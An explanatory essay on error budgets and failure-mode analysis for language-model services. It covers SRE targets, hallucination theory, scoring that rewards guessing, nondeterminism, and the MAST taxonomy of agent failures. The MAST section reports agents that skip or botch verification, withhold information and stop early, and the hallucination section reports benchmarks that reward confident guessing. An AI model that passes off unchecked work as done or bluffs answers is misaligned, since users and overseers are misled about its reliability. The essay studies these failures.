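# Error budgets and failure-mode analysis for systems built on language models

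## Service targets, error budgets and language-model components

An error budget is the amount of failure that the people responsible for a service agree to allow over a set period. If a website is supposed to answer 99.9% of requests successfully, the other 0.1% is its error budget. The practice comes from site reliability engineering, which Google developed more than twenty years ago by applying software engineering methods to running large computer systems. Google published a book on the subject in 2016 and a second edition ten years later, which Beyer and Huska announced in *SRE book second edition* (2026). *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues about AI in operations, still describes error budgets as standard in the industry.

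Many services now use a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, for part of their work. The model can give different answers to the same request, and some of its wrong answers look exactly like right ones. Engineers developed error budgets for software that mostly failed in more obvious ways.

### Fault, error and failure

Researchers who study dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech treats the three words as synonyms. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides widely used definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of the error.

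Say a programmer types the wrong tax rate for one region into a table. That is a fault, and it lies dormant until somebody in the region places an order. The program then computes a wrong total, which is an error. If the total reaches the customer's invoice, the service has failed; if a later check catches it, the error never becomes a failure. The chain also runs upwards through a system, because the failure of one component is a fault from the point of view of the system around it. A wrong answer from a language model is therefore a failure of that component, and the larger system may still contain it. (The name "error budget" is loose by this standard, since what the budget counts is failures.)

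The same paper distinguishes content failures, which deliver the wrong information, from timing failures, which deliver information too early or too late. It also separates signaled failures, which the system detects and warns the user about, from unsignaled ones. A fluent wrong answer from a language model is a content failure and usually an unsignaled one. Avižienis and colleagues add that failures can be "subjective and disputable", so somebody has to judge whether one has happened.

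They also define a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable, which allows for some failure. An error budget sets a numerical limit on how frequent failures can be, but it has no built-in measure of severity. Engineers use other tools for that, such as failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure for listing and ranking the ways a system can fail.

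### Indicators, objectives and budgets

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of how well a service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the company's later workbook, recommends building it as a ratio:

indicator = good events / total events

A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a period, and the error budget follows by subtraction:

error budget = 100% − objective

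Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the first book, gives the standard illustration. If a system serves 2.5 million requests in a day with a target of 99.99%, its error budget is 0.01% of those requests, or 250 errors. Older practice counted time instead of requests, so a 99.99% target allowed 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. Google found this less useful because a service spread across the world is nearly always up somewhere.

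Engineers can then measure any incident as a share of the error budget. If the objective is for 99.999% of queries in a quarter to succeed, the budget is 0.001% of queries. A problem that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's queries to fail uses a fifth of that budget.

### Why the target is below 100%

Google's engineers reject 100% reliability as a target, partly because of cost. In their experience, one more step in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before, in spare machines and in the time of engineers who could have been building something else. In Google's example, a service has $1 million in revenue and every request is worth the same. Raising its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% gains 0.09% of requests, worth $900, so the improvement isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that.

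Users also notice little benefit from further improvement once a service fails less often than the phones and networks they use to reach it. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%.

New features, security patches and new hardware also break things. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. A team that had reached 100% reliability and wanted to keep it would have to stop updating its service.

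Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because users come to rely on the performance they get, whatever the published figure. Google's *Service Level Objectives* mentions that the company introduced planned outages for its internal service Chubby because the service had been too available. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, an extract from the 2016 book, lists pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions to the case against a 100% target.

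Of these arguments, the one about unnoticed failures seems the weakest when a language model is involved. It depends on failures being like dropped connections, where the user thinks little of it and tries again, but a user who receives a wrong answer in good English has no reason to try again.

Google's engineers also did not consider all failures equally serious, and a simple count of failed requests would not capture the difference. They describe an application that stores contacts. Profile pictures that sometimes fail to load are a nuisance to fix quickly, but if the application showed a user's private contacts to a stranger, they would take the whole service down while they repaired it.

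### What happens when the budget runs out

Companies tend to reward developers for releasing features quickly and reliability engineers for keeping the service stable, so the two groups have reason to quarrel over every release. The error budget is meant to settle these disputes by measurement. Product managers set the objective, and the monitoring system measures performance against it. Releases can go out as long as some budget remains. Once failures have used it up, releases stop for a time and the effort goes into testing and resilience. Milder versions slow releases as the budget shrinks. Developers who can see how much budget remains tend to become careful on their own, since an empty budget would delay their next launch. Google concedes that the scheme depends on reliability engineers having real authority to stop a launch.

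Thurgood wrote such a policy for an imaginary game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent problems. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong. The team must also work on reliability if failures were miscategorized and so not counted against the budget, when counting them would have shown that the service missed its objective. Such miscategorization could be routine in a service built on a language model.

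In 2016, teams managed their error budgets largely by hand. According to *Googleが「SREの教科書」を10年ぶりに全面改訂 “システム運用の常識”はどう変わった？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site ＠IT, Google now describes a shift towards objectives that follow the user's experience, automatic enforcement of the budget policy, and alerts based on burn rate, which is how fast a service is consuming its budget. Google's engineers have also become more critical of waiting for things to break. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering and major outages in which no component fails.

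### How a language model produces an answer

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software around it then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply.

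If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and its model has written "You can return the shoes within", the model might give "30" a probability of 90%, "60" a probability of 7% and "14" a probability of 3%. Over many identical requests, sampling from these probabilities would give about one customer in ten a wrong deadline. The model continues from whichever token is drawn, so the rest of the sentence will fit "60" as smoothly as it would have fitted "30".

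Engineers can often adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the software squares the probabilities before rescaling, so the three options above become about 99.3%, 0.6% and 0.1%. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%.

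Low temperature makes answers more uniform but not necessarily more accurate. If the model had ranked "60" first, the same setting would have given nearly every customer the wrong deadline. Even at a temperature of zero, replies can differ in practice, because servers process requests in batches and small rounding differences can change which of two closely ranked tokens is chosen.

Sampling makes diagnosis harder too. An engineer who repeats the affected customer's question word for word will see the right answer nine times out of ten. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive if engineers cannot reliably reproduce the conditions that activate it.

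### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts in several steps, using tools. The model cannot open a database itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with another request. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is called a trace.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents at Google that investigate problems in live services and repair them if the company has granted them enough autonomy. One repair is to "drain" a group of machines by directing traffic away from it, which may be harmless when traffic is low but dangerous at a regional peak. The agent therefore cannot run the command directly. It sends the request to a separate control system, which first checks that enough capacity is available. Google also assesses the risk of each proposed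 action under current conditions, including the state of the error budget. Such precautions matter more for agents than for systems that only answer questions, because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reads about it.

### Success codes, wrong answers and model judges

Web services use HTTP, the protocol that browsers and applications use to communicate with servers, to report the outcome of each request with a three-digit code. A code of 200 means success, and any code in the 500s means that the server failed. In the worked example in Google's workbook chapter, only the 500s count against the objective, and every other response counts as a success. A server that runs a language model returns a 200 when it returns some text, whether or not the text is true.

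Google's engineers knew about this gap long before language models widened it. *Monitoring Distributed Systems* lists a success code with the wrong content as an implicit error, and warns that only end-to-end tests can detect it. Google recommended tracking correctness in all systems, but noted that it often depends on the data and so is usually not for reliability engineers to guarantee. That division of labour was sensible when wrong content came from a bad record in another team's database, but it is harder to defend when the component that answers the request also generates the answer.

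The workbook chapter describes two ways to measure correctness. Engineers can run the system on cases whose correct outputs they already know and count the matches, provided the cases resemble real use. Or they can sample real outputs and check them with a separate, probably more expensive method. The first approach is close to what AI developers call a test set, a fixed collection of cases with a way of grading them.

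Judging whether an output is acceptable is difficult when the output is a paragraph of prose, because there may be many acceptable ways to write it. One common solution is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Papapanagiotou and colleagues use one in nightly tests on recent incidents to compare an agent's reasoning and tool calls with reference records. Ordinary code grades the final repair and accepts it only if it matches the reference exactly, including the program and version, so a vague suggestion to roll something back is rejected.

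The caution is reasonable, since a judge is also a language model and makes mistakes. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways any detecting mechanism can fail, by raising a false alarm or by giving no alarm when something has gone wrong. A judge can do both, so an indicator built on its grades will contain both kinds of mistake.

### An invented refund assistant

The example here is an online shop with a refund assistant. The shop, the assistant and all figures about them are invented. The assistant is an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day. It has three tools: one looks up orders in the order database, one fetches the text of the returns policy so that the assistant can explain it, and one issues refunds.

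Suppose that on one day 10 conversations end in a server error and 9,990 finish normally, but 400 of the latter contain a wrong answer. An indicator based on status codes is 99.9%, while one based on correct answers is 95.9%.

In one of the 400, the fault is that somebody forgot to delete the old policy page when the shop shortened its return period from 60 days to 30. The error occurs when the assistant fetches that page and works from the wrong period, and the failure occurs when the customer reads that she has 60 days. A careful reader of the same page would have given the same answer, so unlucky sampling was not the cause. The customer sends the shoes back on day 45. If the refund tool checks the date itself, the shop will refuse the refund that the assistant promised her in writing.

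## Why engineers treat model error as a normal condition

Deleting the old policy page would stop the refund assistant from quoting 60 days, but the next wrong answer will have some other cause. Engineers who give the assistant an error budget assume they will never remove every fault, an assumption that predates language models.

Ghemawat, Gobioff and Leung (2003), in *The Google File System*, described a storage system that ran on hundreds or thousands of machines made from cheap parts. They started from the premise that "component failures are the norm rather than the exception", because with so many machines, some would be out of order at any given time and some would never recover. They had already seen problems caused by software bugs, human mistakes, and failures of disks, memory, connectors, networks and power supplies. They concluded that the system had to monitor its parts, detect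 errors and recover automatically.

If a machine breaks down once every three years on average, someone who owns one can treat a breakdown as bad luck, but someone who owns 1,000 has a breakdown almost every day and needs a routine for it. Google's routine was to keep several copies of all data on different machines, so that when one failed, the system could read from another and make a fresh copy.

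Some engineers who build agents have adopted the premise that model error is a normal condition. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the unreliability of agents to developers treating a probabilistic processor as if it were ordinary deterministic software. It proposes surrounding the model with a deterministic program that enforces rules at each step. As a perspective paper, it argues for this diagnosis more than it tests it.

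### Dead disks and fluent answers

The comparison with storage has a weak point, because storage failures are easy to detect. A dead disk stops responding, and the system soon detects it. Disks can also corrupt data silently, but engineers can catch this with a checksum, a short number that takes little computation. The system computes the checksum when it writes the data and again when it reads them back, and a mismatch reveals the damage.

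*A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) explains that a language model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. A wrong deadline is therefore written in the same confident prose as the right one. A program can check some outputs, such as a date against a database, but there is no general automatic test for truth, so much of the prose goes unchecked.

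Spare copies protect less against model errors than against disk failures. Three disks in different machines rarely lose the same file on the same day, but three copies of one model have the same gaps in their training and are likely to fail on the same question. The storage engineers' premise that components will fail applies to models too, but it doesn't justify being relaxed about those failures. Cheap disks were tolerable only because failures were easy to detect and the disks were inexpensive to replace.

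### A lower limit on wrong answers

Engineers expect disks to fail because they wear out, but the reason to expect errors from language models is statistical. Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues, then at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, make the best-known version of this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which analyses hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

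In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is called a base model. Researchers have proved that a well-trained base model will produce certain kinds of error even if its training text contains none.

Their proof links writing valid statements to recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them from the training text (and so valid) and half drawn at random from all the plausible errors. The recognition task is to sort the pile. Any language model can serve as the sorter, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

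error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling those probabilities.

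The sorter can make two kinds of mistake. It labels an error as valid only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so a mistake of this kind adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in sorting. The sorter can also label a valid statement as an error, which happens when the model gives a statement from the training text a probability of 1/|E| or less. A calibrated model produces statements this improbable about as often as they appear in the text. Valid statements this improbable make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are only |V| valid statements, so the rest of the improbable statements it produces must be errors.

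Suppose a base model has to state the birthday of someone whose birthday was missing from its training text, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the sorter labels every date an error, including the true one. It therefore mislabels the valid half of the pile, so its error rate is 50%. The formula then puts the lower limit on the model's error rate at 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

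Spelling and grammar are different because they follow patterns. A model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones, so the sorting error is low and the formula has little effect.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a base model will face a fact it has never seen. The method uses the items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many the sample has missed. If a bird-watcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear there only once, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

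That 20% is approximate because the theorem behind it subtracts three terms: δ, which measures miscalibration; a small term that depends on how many wrong answers are possible; and a larger term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Before subtracting δ, the guaranteed minimum error rate for dates is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million.

An earlier form of the result appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) notes an oddity in that paper's framework, which has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as whatever the source of the training documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement missing from Wikipedia, even a true one. The later papers avoid this by starting from an abstract division of statements into valid ones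 and errors, but anyone who applies the result still has to decide which statements are valid.

The theorem does not explain every hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on web pages and in other works' references, so models should rarely invent them, but invented references have been a prominent problem. The researchers suggest that this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do.

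Other errors disappear when the model improves. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. An engineer who treats every wrong answer as normal model error would miss fixes like this one.

### Guessing and abstaining

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model is badly calibrated. It never states a birthday, though its training text contains many. Its miscalibration, δ, is large, so the theorem's lower limit on the error rate falls to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a simple system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator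 and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Developers refine base models in a second stage, post-training, which could teach the models to abstain when they are unsure. According to Kalai and colleagues, it does this less than it could because developers grade models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave a little.

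OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even though it abstained more often, the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

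One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 puts that threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Teachers and examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the benchmark question, so that a model can adjust to it.

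The *Nature* paper reports a test of a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table gives the results over 4,326 questions with no stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard |
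|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

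Some leaderboards now deduct points for wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, on one of them in late 2026, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience*. But its overall score of 46 was behind Gemini 4 Carbon's 54 and Claude Opus 5.5's 48.

Researchers have also tried rewarding abstention during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. However, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) describes how training that penalizes errors can collapse when the model can abstain, and offers a fix.

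Even a model that always abstained when unsure would make some mistakes, because models can reproduce common human misconceptions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites this as a reason not to equate wrong answers with random guesses. If a model has learned a misconception thoroughly, it will give the same wrong answer twice, and a safeguard that checks whether two answers agree will let it through.

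The shop can reduce the refund assistant's wrong answers by accepting more conversations in which the assistant says it doesn't know and passes the customer to a person. If a wrong promise does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and a handover does neither harm nor good, the assistant should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A service level indicator that counts handovers and wrong answers as equally bad would recreate the problem with the benchmarks, because the assistant could only gain by guessing.

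### Different answers at temperature zero

Giving wrong answers and giving different answers each time are separate problems with language models, though people often confuse them. Replies can vary even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured this variation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, and having it write 1,000 tokens each time.

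The 1,000 replies included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Rounding differences determined which of the two continuations the model produced. They arise because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits would compute 1000 + 4 as 1000, and adding another 4 would still give 1000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1008 and round that to 1010.

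The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which is the number of requests the server is handling together, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor work in parallel and may finish in any order. Thinking Machines showed that this is not the cause here by repeating the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times and getting exactly the same result every time.

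The researchers rewrote three of these routines so that the order of addition stayed the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then came out identical. To measure the slowdown, they used a smaller model to generate 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. Standard software took 26 seconds, their first version took 55, and an improved version took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. A team that needs to reproduce an incident exactly may find that slowdown acceptable.

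Making a model's output repeatable doesn't make it accurate. Queens is part of New York City, so the first disagreement among the Feynman replies involved no error. Deterministic software, like a low temperature, would repeat a wrong deadline as reliably as a right one. Researchers therefore measure consistency over repeated runs separately from accuracy. Variation can also be useful. The safeguard in the *Nature* experiment uses it to detect guesses, and if the software forced both answers to be identical, every guess would pass.

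### The normalization of deviance

One objection to treating errors as normal is that people stop minding them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets, after earlier flights. The shuttle had come back safely each time, and NASA judged each new flight against what it had accepted on the last one. Over several years a cautious standard became a very risky one, though nobody had decided to lower it.

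The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to language models in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). He worries that companies increasingly let agents take consequential actions based on unchecked outputs, and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared the concern and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, before it caused an economic loss big enough to make headlines.

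Willison's own habits have since changed in a way that fits this pattern. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* contrasts his earlier rule, never to commit AI-written code he couldn't explain to somebody else, with his admission about a year later that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production. His reason was that the coding agents had become more reliable. That may well be true, and less checking may be the right response. But Vaughan's account would also predict a gradual impression that things are going well just before an accident.

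Defenders of error budgets can reply that "normal" can describe errors engineers have planned for or errors they have merely become used to. Google's storage engineers expected disks to fail and built a system that could survive it, whereas NASA came to accept damage to a shuttle booster joint that was never designed to withstand it. Rehberger himself regards language models as unreliable components that a system should not trust, much as the storage engineers regarded cheap disks.

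A written limit also makes drift easier to see. Suppose 4% of the refund assistant's answers are wrong in the first month, and the rate then rises by a tenth every month. A manager who compares each month with the one before sees small increases, such as from 4% to 4.4%, and may never find a reason to act, although the rate passes 11% within a year. With a limit of 5%, the assistant exceeds its error budget in the fourth month. The shop can still raise the limit, but somebody has to propose it and give a reason.

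This reply is convincing for frequent errors that the shop measures, but much weaker for the attacks that worry Rehberger, because an assistant that nobody has attacked yet will have used none of its budget, however vulnerable it is. For the same reason, it matters what a budget counts. Before Challenger, a budget for lost shuttles would have shown nothing wrong, while a budget that allowed no damaged O-rings would have been exceeded years earlier.

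## Listing and ranking failure modes: 1,642 agent traces and a refund assistant

NASA could have set a limit on damaged O-rings because its engineers already knew about the damage. The shop also has to know how its refund assistant can fail before deciding what to count. Engineers call each distinct way of failing a failure mode. They can list failure modes by studying a design in advance or by reading records of systems in use. The best-known list for language-model agents comes from reading records.

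### Reading traces without a checklist

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents work together. In one of them, ChatDev, the agents play staff at a software company, such as a chief executive, a programmer and a reviewer, and talk to each other until they have produced a program. The researchers measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven open-source systems, though on different tasks.

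Six experts began with 150 traces from five of the systems working on programming and mathematics problems. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. They used grounded theory, a method from sociology that starts without preset categories, so they were not limited to failures somebody had already thought of. They labelled any behaviour that looked like a failure, compared it with earlier cases, merged or split the labels, and stopped when further reading turned up nothing new.

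The definitions also had to mean the same thing to different readers. Three annotators labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, on 15 traces in total, and spent about ten hours on the discussions alone. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which makes allowance for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

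A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance is necessary here because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who nearly always wrote "absent" would often agree.

In the final rounds, agreement between the annotators averaged 0.88. That is high, but they labeled only a handful of traces and had just spent hours settling the definitions. When people applied the finished definitions to two systems that hadn't been used to develop them, agreement was 0.79. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone who wants to use the list on a new system.

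### The fourteen modes

The researchers named their list MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 modes in three categories.

| Category | Failure mode | What the agent does | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | Repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Does not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobey task specification | Breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
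| | Loss of conversation history | Loses recent parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | Acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Reasoning-action mismatch | Acts differently from its own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | Proceeds on unclear information | 6.8% |
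| | Conversation reset | Restarts the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | Disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Information withholding | Does not pass on something important | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | Checks the work badly | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skips all or part of the check | 8.2% |
| | Premature termination | Stops before the task is done | 6.2% |

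The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all failures found, not of all runs. A single run can contain several failure modes. In one trace, an agent working with a phone service didn't tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. An engineer who saw only the failed logins couldn't have known whether the first agent had withheld the format, the supervisor had ignored it, or the software had dropped that part of the conversation, each of which needs a different repair.

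The chess program that ChatDev wrote is an example of incomplete verification. It passed the review phases because the code compiled, but no agent had checked it against the rules of chess, and it was unusable.

MAST has no entry for a plain factual error. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that models hallucinate but focus on failures that better system design might prevent. The list therefore omits the refund assistant's most obvious problem, telling customers something false about the returns policy.

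### A model judge reads the rest

People could not read all 1,642 traces at this level of detail, so the researchers used OpenAI's o1 as a judge. They gave it each trace, the failure-mode definitions and some human-labelled examples. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Without the examples, kappa fell to 0.58.

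The judge found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was one the experts had not marked. Both kinds of mistake affect the percentages in the table. Some modes also tend to occur together and look alike, and the researchers warn that an automated judge may confuse them.

The percentages also depend on which systems were in the collection. CodeLlama-7b, a small model from 2023, supplied 200 of the traces, and the judge found step repetition in 196 of them. The researchers ran another open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in two systems on the same set of programming tasks. It failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 traces in ChatDev, but in only 3 of 100 in MetaGPT, another simulated software company. Since the model and the tasks were the same, the difference must come from the software around the model.

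### Changing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues argue from such results that many failures come from the system's design and would persist with a better model. They tested this by changing ChatDev while keeping the same model. In some traces, the chief product officer agent had ended a discussion before the chief executive agent agreed, so they rewrote the role instructions to let only the superior agent end a conversation. They also told the reviewing agents to pay more attention to edge cases.

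ChatDev's success on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or from 8 tasks to 11. The paper reports this as an improvement of 9.4%, meaning percentage points. Three extra tasks could easily be luck, and the researchers changed two things together, so the gain can't be attributed to the chief executive agent alone. A bigger change, which sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied with every review, raised the total to 13 tasks.

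The experiment on AG2, a toolkit for building agents, is more convincing because the researchers used 200 mathematics problems and repeated each test six times. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Splitting the work among three specialized agents raised it only to 85.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Both changes helped with the newer GPT-4o. Design therefore matters, but a team can't assume that a repair that worked with one model will work with the next.

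### What newer models get wrong

MAST's percentages come from models dating from 2023 to early 2025 and are now out of date. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied its list of failure modes to 310 traces from three newer models. Each model ran an agent that had to use logs, measurements and alerts to find the causes of faults in a computer system. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, give further figures for the same three models.

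| Model | True causes found, on average | Failure modes per failed run | Incorrect verification in failed runs | Incorrect verification in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other mode. Part of that gap follows almost by definition, because a failed run often ends with the agent accepting a wrong diagnosis, and anyone who knows the diagnosis was wrong will look for a bad check and probably find one. This explains the figures for successful runs less easily. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successes also contained a bad check, which happened to do no harm. Sebin and colleagues call the mode fatal in one part of their article and recoverable in another, and the figures partly support both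 descriptions.

Step repetition, the most frequent mode in MAST, appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Sebin and colleagues think repetition is often useful in this work, since an agent may query the same measurement again to see whether a service has stabilized. But Jha and colleagues found that nearly all the repeated tool calls they examined were retries of failed calls. Either way, an error budget that counted every repeated step as a failure would penalize many successful runs.

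The three models also needed different fixes. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of traces, while Gemini never did. For Gemini, Sebin and colleagues recommend letting a run end only when a tool outside the model confirms, for example, that the alert has cleared. Kimi often stopped too early or failed to detect that it had finished, so they recommend having an ordinary program control when it stops.

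A failure mode that is rare in one design can be common in another. *Ask Your Advisor* (October 2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, names ignored input from another agent as one of the two dominant errors in failed runs, along with incorrect verification. Ignored input made up only 1.9% of the failures in MAST, but an agent with an adviser has many more chances to ignore advice.

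In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) reports that early testers complained of familiar failures in the new models, which got stuck in unproductive loops and ended some tasks too soon. OpenAI believes that some of the testers missed last-minute improvements. These complaints can't provide a failure rate, but they suggest that step repetition and premature termination should stay on the list.

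### Gaps in the catalogue

The six experts stopped reading when new traces no longer produced new modes, but that only shows they had exhausted the modes in traces of that kind. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) presents 65 types of failure, drawn from research papers and from problems that developers reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of the GitHub cases, 63% belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. That figure is uncertain. When the researchers examined 50 cases one by one, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Matching by type had suggested 33, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. By either method, MAST could not express most of the 50 cases. Developers on GitHub report trouble with installing, connecting and maintaining agents, which a transcript of agents talking to each other would rarely show.

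Entries can also become irrelevant. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different owners and keep information private from one another. Three of MAST's modes (step repetition, conversation reset and loss of conversation history) don't occur among these agents because they require a shared process. Some of the agents' other failures aren't in MAST, because they can only arise between parties with separate interests.

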